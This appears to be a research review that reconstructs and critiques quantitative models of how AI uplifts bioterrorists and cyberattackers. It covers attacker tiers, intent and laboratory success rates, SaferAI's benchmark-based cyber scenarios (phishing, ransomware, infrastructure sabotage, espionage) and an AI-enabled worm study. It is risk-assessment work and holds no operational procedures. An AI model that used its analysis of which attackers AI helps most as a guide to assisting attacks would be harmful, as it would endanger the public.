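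Righetti calls the last row expected deaths, but the central figures are medians of the simulated totals. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is closer to an average, which a few very large epidemics pull above the median. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,100 deaths a year at baseline and 28,400 in the scenario, twice the published figures. Averaging over all the uncertainty would give still higher totals. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, their average is about four times their median, or some 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and nearly 60,000 in the scenario. The increase is about sevenfold on either measure, but the difference between them matters when comparing the totals with another model's expected harm.

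Another scenario adds virus discovery, in which AI or another technology helps identify a more dangerous virus. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million, which raises the median to 52,000 deaths a year (4,000 to 985,000). Righetti applies these changes equally to all attackers, so each tier's share of the deaths stays the same.

### Which tier carries the risk

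Righetti does not publish risk shares, so the shares below and the rest of the arithmetic on shares are reconstructions from the central values.

| Tier | Attackers a year | Chance that each one releases a virus | Releases a year | Risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | | | | |
| PhDs | 0.045 | 13.4% | 0.0060 | 74% |
| STEM bachelors | 0.6 | 0.26% | 0.0016 | 19% |
| Others | 2 | 0.026% | 0.0005 | 6% |
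| **AI Lab and Ops Coach** | | | | |
| PhDs | 0.045 | 26.8% | 0.0121 | 21% |
| STEM bachelors | 1.2 | 2.9% | 0.0343 | 60% |
| Others | 4 | 0.26% | 0.0104 | 18% |

A fifth of releases become epidemics, so the totals give an epidemic probability of 0.16% a year at baseline and 1.14% in the scenario. These are close to the simulation's 0.15% and 1.05%, which suggests the reconstruction is about right.

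At baseline, PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk, although they make up fewer than 2% of the attackers. A PhD tries only about once every 22 years, but is about 50 times as likely to release a virus as a STEM bachelor who tries. After uplift, STEM bachelors account for 60% of the risk and PhDs for 21%. The PhDs' share falls even though their releases double, because releases by STEM bachelors rise 22-fold.

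The attacker numbers look high compared with the historical record. They imply more than 80 attempts in three decades, while one database Righetti consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Some attempts never become public, and experts told Righetti that the true number of people in the US who intend to use ricin, a poison, could be over 30 times the official figure. The intent rate is also meant to describe people who could succeed. People with no realistic chance may never try, so weak attackers could make far fewer attempts than the numbers imply without changing the risk estimate.

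#### Why PhDs lead at baseline

The model includes about 130 times as many STEM bachelors as PhDs, but a PhD is 20 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and about 2.6 times as likely to succeed operationally. On ability alone, STEM bachelors would account for more of the risk, with 52,000 people able to release a virus compared with 20,100 PhDs. PhDs account for more only because the model assumes they are ten times as likely to try.

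The baseline ranking therefore depends on how intent rates differ between tiers, which is one of the least certain inputs. If PhDs were 2.6 times as likely to try as STEM bachelors, the two tiers would tie. If all three tiers had the same intent rate, PhDs would carry only 16% of the baseline risk. Righetti's reasons for giving PhDs a higher rate are plausible, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a professional anthrax researcher. But one case can't show whether the difference is tenfold or twofold, and some of the reviewers thought that people with technical degrees would be less inclined to try.

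The scenario's ranking is more robust. PhDs would have to be about 14 times as likely to try as STEM bachelors, rather than the scenario's 5 times, to carry as much of the risk. Even if every PhD succeeded in the laboratory, PhDs would carry 40% of the risk and STEM bachelors 46%.

Disagreement about laboratory success affects the baseline ranking less. With the survey's figures, 11% and 1%, PhDs would account for about 61% of the baseline risk. With the midpoints of the twelve experts' ranges, 65% and 2.5%, they would account for about 82%.

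Averaging over the ranges doesn't change the ranking here, though it did in the two-tier example. If each range is lognormal, multiplying the averages gives PhDs between 64% and 69% of the baseline risk, depending on how one treats the intent rate of the "others" tier. PhDs stay first because their intent rate is proportionally as uncertain as that of STEM bachelors. Righetti names uncertainty about PhDs' intent and the chance of a very severe epidemic as the two main reasons for the wide range of the baseline results. One would expect uncertainty about PhDs' intent to matter this much if they carry most of the baseline risk and their intent rate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

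#### Where the additional risk comes from

Marginal risk, the increase from baseline to scenario, is distributed differently from total risk. STEM bachelors account for 67% of the increase, others for 20% and PhDs for 12%. Risk from the "others" tier grows almost as steeply as risk from STEM bachelors (20-fold against 22-fold), but the tier adds less than a third as much risk because its baseline is a third of theirs. Risk from PhDs only doubles, but it contributes to the increase because their baseline is so much larger.

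### How much depends on more people trying

The scenario changes both ability and intent, but the AI tests that define it measure only ability. Holding the intent rates at baseline shows how much of the increase comes from assuming that more people would try.

| What changes | Chance of an epidemic each year | PhDs' share | STEM bachelors' share | Others' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.16% | 74% | 19% | 6% |
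| Intent rates only | 0.20% | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Laboratory success only | 0.69% | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Both | 1.14% | 21% | 60% | 18% |

With intent held constant, the risk rises about fourfold instead of sevenfold. Higher laboratory success alone accounts for 54% of the full increase, and higher intent alone for 4%. The other 42% occurs only when both rise, because the additional people who try are then much more likely to succeed. So nearly half of the increase depends on the doubling of intent, for which Righetti gives a reason but no data.

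STEM bachelors still overtake PhDs when intent is constant, but they account for half of the risk rather than 60%. Part of the difference arises because the scenario keeps PhDs' intent rate at 0.3 per million, even though they also become twice as likely to succeed in the laboratory. If better prospects doubled intent in every tier, the total risk would rise further, to 1.38% a year, and PhDs would account for 35% of it. The intent assumption therefore affects the size of the increase more than it affects which tier comes first.

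STEM bachelors' laboratory success rate would not have to reach 11% for them to carry as much risk as PhDs. If nothing else changed from the baseline, they would match PhDs at a rate of about 3.9%, which is inside the range Righetti considers plausible without AI. If AI also doubled PhDs' success rate, STEM bachelors would need about 7.7%.

### A trial close to the threshold

One trial, with Righetti as a senior author, has tested something similar to the "AI Lab Coach" threshold. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters.

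Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who didn't have AI (6.6%). A 10-percentage-point improvement over the internet group would have meant about 13 successes with AI. The trial therefore provides no evidence that mid-2025 models had reached the threshold. However, it was shorter than the three-month trial that Righetti describes, and most of its participants were still undergraduates.

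The study by Hong and colleagues did not rule out a smaller benefit. The AI group tended to get further through the steps, and a statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated a 1.32-fold improvement in completing the core sequence, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.32-fold improvement to the laboratory success of the two lower tiers would raise the total risk in Righetti's model by about 8%. Applying 2.35 instead would raise it by about 35%, and PhDs would still account for 55% of the total. On this evidence, mid-2025 AI would not have changed the baseline ranking. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is only weak evidence about current ones.

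The 6.6% success rate without AI is also well above the 1% that the model assumes for STEM bachelors. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and most attended nearly every session, while the model's 1% includes attackers who would give up early. Still, if the true baseline for STEM bachelors were 6.6%, they would already account for about 61% of the risk, and PhDs for about 36%.

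### Values that differ between tables

Righetti's summary tables label the operational row as the percentage of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Taken literally, this means PhDs fail 67% of the time and the other tiers 26% of the time. But a more detailed table gives nearly the same numbers as success rates, and the discussion explains why PhDs should do better than the others, so the summary label must be a mistake.

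Reading the row as failure is an easy mistake to miss because it gives an epidemic probability of 0.18% a year, which is also close to the published 0.15%. But it would reverse the ranking, putting STEM bachelors at 50% of the baseline risk and PhDs at 33%. The number of capable people is a better check than the total. The simulation's median is 89,000, while the success reading implies about 124,000 and the failure reading about 306,000.

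The operational success rate of the two lower tiers also varies. It is 26% in the results, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the discussion of the evidence. The table shows what each value does to the shares, with PhDs kept at 67%:

| Operational success of the lower tiers | PhDs' share, baseline to scenario | STEM bachelors' share, baseline to scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74% to 21% | 19% to 60% |
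| 33% | 70% to 18% | 23% to 63% |
| 50% | 60% to 12% | 30% to 67% |

In every row, PhDs account for the largest share of the risk at baseline, and STEM bachelors account for the largest share after uplift. The laboratory success rate for the "others" tier is 0.05% in one table and 0.1% in the summary, but this discrepancy matters even less, because using the lower value raises the PhDs' baseline share only from 74% to 77%.

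The intent rate has a larger discrepancy. An appendix gives the average person about a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously pursuing epidemic terrorism in a given year. The model uses 0.03 per million for STEM bachelors, which is 30 times higher. If all three intent rates were 30 times too high, the total risk would fall 30-fold and each tier's share would stay the same. If only the rates for the two lower tiers were too high by that factor, PhDs would carry about 85% of the risk even after uplift, and the conclusion that STEM bachelors take over would no longer hold.

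### Changing one or two assumptions

Righetti also varies two inputs for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and reports the median deaths per year. Raising their laboratory success rate alone to 10% keeps deaths below 10,000, and raising their intent rate alone to one per million keeps deaths below 33,000. Raising both results in more than 100,000 deaths.

The central values show why the combination is so much worse:

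| STEM bachelors' laboratory success | Their intent rate, per million | Epidemic risk from STEM bachelors | Epidemic risk from all tiers | Median deaths a year in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.03% | 0.16% | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.31% | 0.44% | under 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.04% | 1.17% | under 33,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 10.4% | 10.5% | over 100,000 |

Assuming higher laboratory success multiplies the risk from people with STEM bachelor's degrees by 10, and assuming higher intent multiplies it by about 33. Making both changes multiplies it by 333, an increase of 10.4 percentage points. Adding the two separate increases would predict only about 1.3 points, an eighth as much, so testing one assumption at a time would miss most of the increase.

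Total risk is equally sensitive to proportional changes in the tier's intent rate and its laboratory success rate. Intent had the larger effect in the separate results because it was changed 33-fold and laboratory success only tenfold. A small percentage change in either rate changes total risk by that percentage multiplied by the tier's share of the risk. That share is 19% at baseline and 70% once laboratory success has reached 10%, so an error in the intent rate that had little effect before AI has nearly four times the effect afterwards.

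The most alarming combination is unlikely by Righetti's own estimates. It assumes an intent rate of one per million, which is more than three times the top of the 90% range for STEM bachelors and nearly 17 times the rate in the "Lab and Ops Coach" scenario. The sweep is more useful as a warning about estimating ability and intent separately. Righetti thinks it plausible that easier attacks would attract more attackers, in which case separate estimates could badly understate the risk.

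### Attackers outside the model

The PhDs are the strongest attackers in this model, but they are weak by the standards of biological weapons programmes. Righetti defines five classes of attacker and models only the two with the fewest resources, both made up of one to five people with a budget between $10,000 and $1 million. The weakest class left out consists of groups with up to tens of relevant PhDs and $1 million to $100 million. The strongest consists of world-class teams, probably state-backed, that could spend up to $10 billion. Aum Shinrikyo falls outside the model because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

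The model therefore can't be used to compare the risk from states or larger groups with the risk from individuals. Montague's argument that ideologically motivated organisations are the main danger could be right even if every number in the model were correct. The 74% and 21% are shares of the risk from individuals and very small groups, and adding any other tier would reduce them. If larger groups and states contributed as much baseline risk as the model's three tiers combined, the PhDs' share would fall from 74% to 37%.

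Righetti chose individuals partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. Larger groups may already be capable, so AI would multiply their chance of success by less. But the risk AI adds also depends on how likely attackers are to succeed without it. If the excluded attackers had a 1% chance of causing an epidemic each year and AI doubled it, AI would add one percentage point of annual risk, slightly more than it adds across all three modelled tiers in the "Lab and Ops Coach" scenario. Righetti does not estimate the excluded attackers' chance of success without AI, and suggests treating the model's results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these capabilities.

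## Do cyber risk models show more AI uplift for weak or strong attackers?

Righetti's bioterrorism model leaves out states and larger groups. SaferAI's nine cyber models include them, with attackers ranging from amateurs (OC1 on RAND's scale) to the top-priority units of leading states (OC5). In these models, the uplift from AI has no consistent relation to the attacker's tier. With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rises in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest proportional rise is for the weakest attacker, an amateur who sends phishing emails, but there is no steady trend by tier across the other eight scenarios.

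The models are also a poor test of the question, because the target and the method of attack change along with the attacker.

### The nine scenarios

| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | One amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Deceiving staff in order to redirect a payment |
| OC2 data breach | One to three people with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data, such as clinics and law firms | Buying stolen logins, copying data and demanding money |
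| OC2 access broker | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing logins and selling them to other criminals |
| OC3 denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms and internet companies | Overloading an online service, sometimes for ransom |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Firms with 75–250 employees | Stealing and encrypting data for ransom |
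| OC3 ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Firms with hundreds to a few thousand employees | Stealing and encrypting data for ransom |
| OC4 small infrastructure | A leading state institution | An electricity company with about 500,000 customers | Sabotage that cuts off power |
| OC4 large infrastructure | A leading state institution | An electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Sabotage that cuts off power |
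| OC5 espionage | The top-priority unit of a leading state | A large defence and aerospace contractor | Stealing designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

When choosing its scenarios, SaferAI favoured attacks that were already common, removed near-duplicates, and dropped any scenario in which it expected AI to make a negligible difference. It also dropped combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure.

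These choices limit what the set can show about tiers. It leaves out attackers who get nothing from AI, so average uplift will look higher than it is. It also leaves out amateurs whom AI enables to do something no amateur can do today, and their uplift might be the largest.

### From benchmark scores to losses

Each model uses the four factors of the risk equation and measures damage in dollars, even for espionage. It breaks down the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers try to achieve during a break-in.

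Experts estimate each factor for an AI system that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. In the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, for example, experts use BountyBench for the number of groups, their attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for the later steps and the damage.

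Nine human experts made the estimates for that one scenario. For the others, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist.

Some of these links between benchmarks and factors are weak. SaferAI acknowledges that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. It also had no benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people). OC1 phishing depends heavily on social engineering, so the largest uplift in the set is an extrapolation from how well AI solves technical puzzles to how much it helps with writing persuasive emails.

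SaferAI reports results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level dates from October 2025, when one leading system solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and another solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The "saturated" level is a hypothetical system that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks.

Turning a score into a level requires a simplifying assumption. The leading system on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

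### Results by tier

| Scenario | Expected harm with late-2025 AI | Success rate with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Rises the most | Rises |
| OC2 data breach | Rises | No improvement |
| OC2 access broker | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 denial of service | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, large firm | Falls | Rises |
| OC4 small infrastructure | Rises | Rises |
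| OC4 large infrastructure | Rises | Rises |
| OC5 espionage | Falls | No improvement |

The simulated experts attributed the OC1 phishing result to things AI could already do well in 2025, such as personalising emails and gathering information about their recipients. SaferAI found no strong relation between attacker tier and efficacy uplift (the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it).

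Volume uplift, the ratio for the number of attacks, comes closer to a pattern. It is largest for OC1 phishing and the OC2 data breach at both levels of AI, and the number of attacks falls for OC5 espionage with late-2025 AI. This would fit the idea that AI mainly lets weak attackers attack more often or attracts more of them. But the pattern rests on two or three scenarios, and volume uplift for the other OC2 scenario isn't among the largest.

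Expected harm and the success rate can move in different directions. In the OC2 data breach, harm rises although the success rate doesn't improve, so the increase comes from the other factors. For ransomware against large firms, the success rate improves and the number of successful attacks rises a little, but expected harm falls. The simulated experts must therefore have expected lower losses per attack, and they mention smaller ransom payments in their explanations.

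Strong attackers may benefit later than weak ones. In the OC4 large infrastructure scenario, the simulated experts consistently thought that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but they expected that a system at the saturated level could. Helping an amateur write a phishing email requires much less AI capability, so the gains would plausibly appear there first.

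### Losses in the ransomware scenario

In SaferAI's appendices, the baseline for ransomware against small firms is 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year, with 6.4% of attempts succeeding and each success costing about $0.8 million. That comes to $102 million a year. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the cost of each success. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay about $550,000.

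The appendices also list the simulated experts' most likely values with AI. Multiplying them gives a rough idea of where the increase comes from:

| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |

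On this reconstruction, expected harm rises about 2.5-fold with late-2025 AI and 5.7-fold with saturated AI. (The baseline differs slightly from SaferAI's $102 million because SaferAI rounded the loss per success.)

SaferAI calculates its own totals from 100,000 simulated draws, which show much more uncertainty than a single product does. With late-2025 AI, the 90% range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, and the most likely value is $103 million. With saturated AI, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million.

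The $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most likely value in a skewed distribution of totals and lies well below the average. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing.

### Which factors account for the uplift

SaferAI uses Shapley values to divide the uplift among the four factors. A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution when one adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order. For a product, the order stops mattering once one takes logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If AI multiplies factor i by rᵢ, that factor's share is

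share of factor i = ln(rᵢ) / Σ |ln(rⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all four factors. A factor that AI reduces gets a negative share.

In the reconstruction above, late-2025 AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.20, attempts by 1.08, the success rate by 1.71 and the loss per success by 1.12. The success rate therefore accounts for 59% of the uplift, the number of groups for 20%, the loss per success for 13% and attempts for 8%. With saturated AI, the success rate accounts for 46% and the number of groups for 33%. SaferAI uses averages rather than most likely values, so its shares will differ somewhat.

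SaferAI finds that no factor is consistently the main one across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounts for most of the change in risk in one scenario may matter little in another, or may fall. The only consistent pattern is that attempts per attacker never account for the largest share of the change. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract more police attention and need infrastructure that attackers don't have. If they are right, the time AI saves an attacker adds less to risk than one might expect.

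AI also doesn't remove every barrier to becoming an attacker. Some of the human experts who discussed the ransomware scenario said the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, a large ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts replied that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a group, although victims may be less likely to believe threats from an unknown group.

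Each share is one factor's portion of the total uplift, so a share can be large even when the total is small. If AI raised one factor by 2% and left the others unchanged, that factor's share would be 100%.

SaferAI also tests which factor causes the most uncertainty about the total. It uses Borgonovo's delta, which compares the spread of simulated totals with the spread that remains when one factor has a known value. A factor's delta is zero if learning its value would change nothing. All four factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty, so learning the exact number of attackers would leave much of that uncertainty in place. In Righetti's biological model, by contrast, the intent of PhD biologists stood out as a source of uncertainty.

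### Why risk appears to fall in two scenarios

For OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms, SaferAI's results suggest that attackers with late-2025 AI would do less harm than attackers without it. SaferAI gives two reasons.

According to the simulated experts, the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. In the espionage scenario, all four factors fell slightly, and multiplying them compounds the reductions. For example, a 10% reduction in each factor lowers the total by 34%.

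This explanation is hard to accept for a state's best hackers, who could stop using a tool that got in their way. Even the simulated experts wrote that OC5 attackers could probably limit the problem. SaferAI's method assumes that every attacker makes full use of AI. Without that assumption, the uplift ratio should rarely fall much below 1.

The other reason is statistical. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

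average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline's most likely number of attackers is 10, with a low of 1 and a high of 40, and the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range from 5 to 15, the average drops by 26%, to 10, although the expert expects no change. If all four factors dropped by 26%, expected harm would fall by 70%.

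This probably affects other scenarios too. SaferAI reports that some factors also fell for the OC2 data breach, the OC2 access broker and OC3 denial of service, but increases in other factors outweighed those decreases. The true uplift in those scenarios may be higher than the published figures.

It could also bias the comparison between tiers. The distortion is greatest where the baseline range is widest and most lopsided, which may be the case for secretive state operations because data on them are presumably scarcest. If so, the method would understate uplift most for the strongest attackers.

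### Why this is not a clean test of tiers

In SaferAI's models, the amateur attacker deceives staff at small firms, while the strongest state unit uses sophisticated malware to steal designs from a defence contractor. Any difference in uplift between them could be due to the attacker, the target or the method. Suppose AI tripled the success rate of phishing and raised the success rate of sabotage by 10%, whoever carried out the attack. A set of models in which weak attackers phish and strong attackers commit sabotage would then show far more uplift for weak attackers, even though the attacker's resources made no difference.

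Human experts' estimates of uplift rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, so a scenario can also show more uplift because more of its factors are tied to BountyBench.

SaferAI built two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims. Each pair keeps the tier and general method the same and changes the size of the target. For OC3 ransomware, SaferAI found little sign of such a move. More groups attacked small firms, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed, and successful attacks grew much more against small firms. For OC4 sabotage, the number of attackers targeting large electricity companies rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks still grew less against large companies.

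In these pairs, the attacker tier and the kind of attack are the same, but expected harm from ransomware rises for small firms and falls for large ones. The narrower ranges may explain part of that fall. Still, when results differ this much within one tier, it is risky to attribute differences between tiers to the attackers.

A clean test would instead keep the target and method the same and change the attacker. For example, the same experts could estimate the success rate of ransomware attacks by OC2, OC3 and OC4 attackers, with and without AI, on a firm with 150 employees and fixed defences. They would need to assume that each attacker had decided to try, since a state would rarely attack such a firm. Separate questions could cover how many attackers there are and how often they attack.

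A study comparing three tiers of attacker seems affordable. SaferAI's human experts each made 50 estimates for their single scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI. The whole exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. With three tiers, ten factors and three settings (no AI and two levels of AI), each expert would make 90 estimates.

An uplift ratio can't be calculated for attacks that a tier never carries out today. If amateurs make no attempts on a uranium plant, for example, the baseline is zero. SaferAI recognises this problem and notes that estimating such attacks from scratch differs from estimating how much an existing risk will grow. For these cases, experts would have to estimate the added losses in dollars.

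### Why the losses cannot be added up

Adding up the losses in a tier's scenarios doesn't give that tier's share of the risk, because each scenario covers only a small part of what the tier does. SaferAI, for example, got its figure of 10 ransomware groups by starting with about 200 OC3 groups that work with ransomware operators. It kept the 40% that target firms of the right size, then the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then the 29% of those that break in by exploiting a software flaw. The scenario therefore covers about 5% of the OC3 groups involved in ransomware. It implies about $21 million a year in ransom payments, compared with $813 million worldwide in 2024.

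The other scenarios may cover a larger or smaller fraction of their tiers. OC3 also has three scenarios, while OC1 and OC5 have one each, so adding up the losses in each tier would partly reflect how many scenarios SaferAI chose to build.

Some harm also spans more than one tier. An OC2 access broker does limited damage directly. Most of the harm comes when someone else buys and uses the stolen logins, and SaferAI counts the resulting ransomware attacks as part of the broker's harm. If an OC3 group carries out such an attack, a complete set of models could count the same loss in both tiers.

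### Which level of AI is closer now

The late-2025 level is out of date. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes leading models around that time as good at finding software flaws but weak at writing exploits for them. Exploit development then improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

The saturated level is probably now the closer match to current AI. The simulated experts expected AI at that level to help with real-world exploits, which is where the big improvement has come. The comparison is indirect because it uses what models can do with real software rather than their benchmark scores. Attackers may also have had to wait for access, since no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when Halstead and Righetti wrote.

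This makes the OC1 phishing result a weaker guide to the present. OC1 phishing has the largest uplift at a level of AI that could help amateurs write emails but could not yet help states much with difficult exploits.

### A worm built by a moderately skilled hacker

Halstead and Righetti model a kind of case that SaferAI's selection tends to exclude, in which AI gives weaker attackers an ability they mostly lack. The case is data-damaging worms, malware that spreads between computers by itself and encrypts, wipes or corrupts their data. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. They think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion.

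Halstead and Righetti identify one main bottleneck, which is developing an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works on widely used software, gives the attacker a high level of control, and spreads without any action by the user. They and most of the people they surveyed judged developing one to be much harder than the rest of the work, often by a factor of ten or more.

The main scenario assumes that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. It also assumes that the AI has no safeguards and that anyone can download it. RAND's levels don't quite fit this attacker, who has the staff of an OC1 or OC2 operation but more time than either.

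#### Two estimates of the damage

Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk with a model that combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the potential damage. In this model, the scenario would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm attack. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to estimate the overall risk directly. In the scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

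The direct estimates may differ from the risk model's partly because they cover all worm attacks in the year, while the model counts only the first major one. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti treat all the figures as accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

When only the first attack counts, a weak attacker adds risk only in years when no one else would have attacked, whereas in the risk equation each tier's harm adds to the total regardless of what the others do. If states have a 20% chance of launching a major worm in a year and newly capable hackers independently have the same chance, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, so the hackers add 16 percentage points. If states already have an 80% chance and the hackers still have 20%, the chance of at least one attack is 84% and the hackers add only 4 points.

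The estimated effect of AI on moderately skilled hackers can therefore depend on assumptions about states. Survey respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-tier attackers are, although the median estimates of total risk were of the same order of magnitude.

#### Whether weaker attackers would use the exploits

The worm estimates don't show that weak attackers gain more from AI than strong ones. The 25% is an assumption, like the 11% laboratory success rate in Righetti's main scenario. States can already develop elite exploits, so AI has less room to improve their chances. But Halstead and Righetti's scenario is mainly useful for showing what would happen if moderately skilled hackers caught up with them.

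History gives mixed evidence about whether weak or strong attackers gain more when attacks become easier. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked advanced exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within three months the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had both used them. For a short time, anyone could use these exploits without the difficult work of developing them. Yet Western governments attributed both attacks to states, WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. In this case, amateurs were not behind the most damaging worms, even though the exploits were public.

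On the other hand, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, and some of the worms infected tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti conclude that many people would release worms again if AI made it easier. One leak is too little evidence to reject their conclusion, but it is a reason to estimate willingness separately from ability.

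#### Comparing worms with ransomware

In the reconstruction above, the increase in SaferAI's ransomware scenario is about $0.5 billion a year at the saturated level. That is far less than the worm estimate, but the scenario covers only about 5% of OC3 ransomware groups. If the other 95% did as much harm per group and gained as much from AI, the increase would be nearly $10 billion a year, about the same as the top of the range for worms. That assumption is generous, because AI seems to help less against large firms.

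Companies' safety plans may pay less attention to this kind of harm. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, these plans typically focus on single events that do large-scale damage, whereas harm from cybercrime accumulates over many incidents.

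## What changes when attackers get more money, time or people?

RAND's levels raise money, time and staff together, and SaferAI's scenarios change the target as well, so neither shows the effect of any single resource. Other work gives a rough answer for each. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, the price of equipment makes little difference within the range experts consider plausible, but the number of months attackers will keep working makes a large difference. When AI agents carry out cyberattacks, more spending brings more success, though each further gain costs more than the last. Extra people seem to help a group mainly by letting it attack more often, and AI can already do part of their work.

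### The price of equipment

Righetti counts people as potential attackers only if they could afford the laboratory equipment. He puts the cost between $10,000 and $100,000, with a best guess of about $30,000. The claims he found range even more widely, from a supplier that says it sells a fairly complete molecular biology laboratory for $1,600 at a profit to an estimate that producing a single virus costs $100,000.

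For any one person, this wealth filter is a step. If entry costs $30,000, someone with $29,000 is out, someone with $31,000 is in, and another million makes no difference. Across a whole tier the response is smooth, because people's savings differ. Righetti judges from US data on wealth and income that about 75% of people could find $10,000 and about 50% could find $100,000, and he starts from a figure of 60%. If price affects every tier in the same proportion, the tiers change like this:

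| Cost of entry | People in the US who could pay | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 75% | 188,000 | 25 million | 250 million |
| Righetti's central case | 60% | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| $100,000 | 50% | 125,000 | 17 million | 167 million |

Cutting the price to a tenth increases the number of people by only 50%, an elasticity of about 0.18. Total risk changes by the same percentage as the tiers, and each tier's share of that risk does not change.

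Free equipment would enlarge the poorest tier of attackers most. Righetti assumes that only 30% of this "others" tier could pay for equipment, compared with 60% of people in the two tiers with degrees. If equipment were free, the "others" tier would therefore grow 3.3-fold and the tiers with degrees 1.7-fold. With his central values, baseline risk would rise by about 77%, and the "others" tier's share of it would rise from 6% to 12%. In the "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario, the risk would roughly double and that share would reach 31%.

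Righetti filters by wealth a second time when he extends his US figures to the world. The US has about a twenty-fifth of the world's population, but he multiplies by only 3.5 or 4, because relevant education and money are concentrated in rich countries. By one count he cites, major countries produce about 11 times as many STEM graduates as the US. If money were no obstacle anywhere, the STEM tier might therefore be about five times its present size. So it matters little whether entry costs $10,000 or $100,000, but it would matter a good deal more if the cost fell to almost nothing.

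In Righetti's model, extra money doesn't raise people's success rate once they are past the filter. The history of Aum Shinrikyo somewhat supports this choice. The cult could spend far more than Righetti's highest entry price, but it failed several times to make biological agents before giving up and making sarin, a nerve gas. One study that Righetti cites suggests the cult lacked hands-on skill. A skilled researcher had needed six months of practice in a leading laboratory to learn a procedure that Aum's scientists couldn't get to work.

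Aum Shinrikyo's money bought it a chemical weapon, but a modeller who had raised their estimate of the cult's chance of success with biological weapons in line with its budget would have badly overestimated it.

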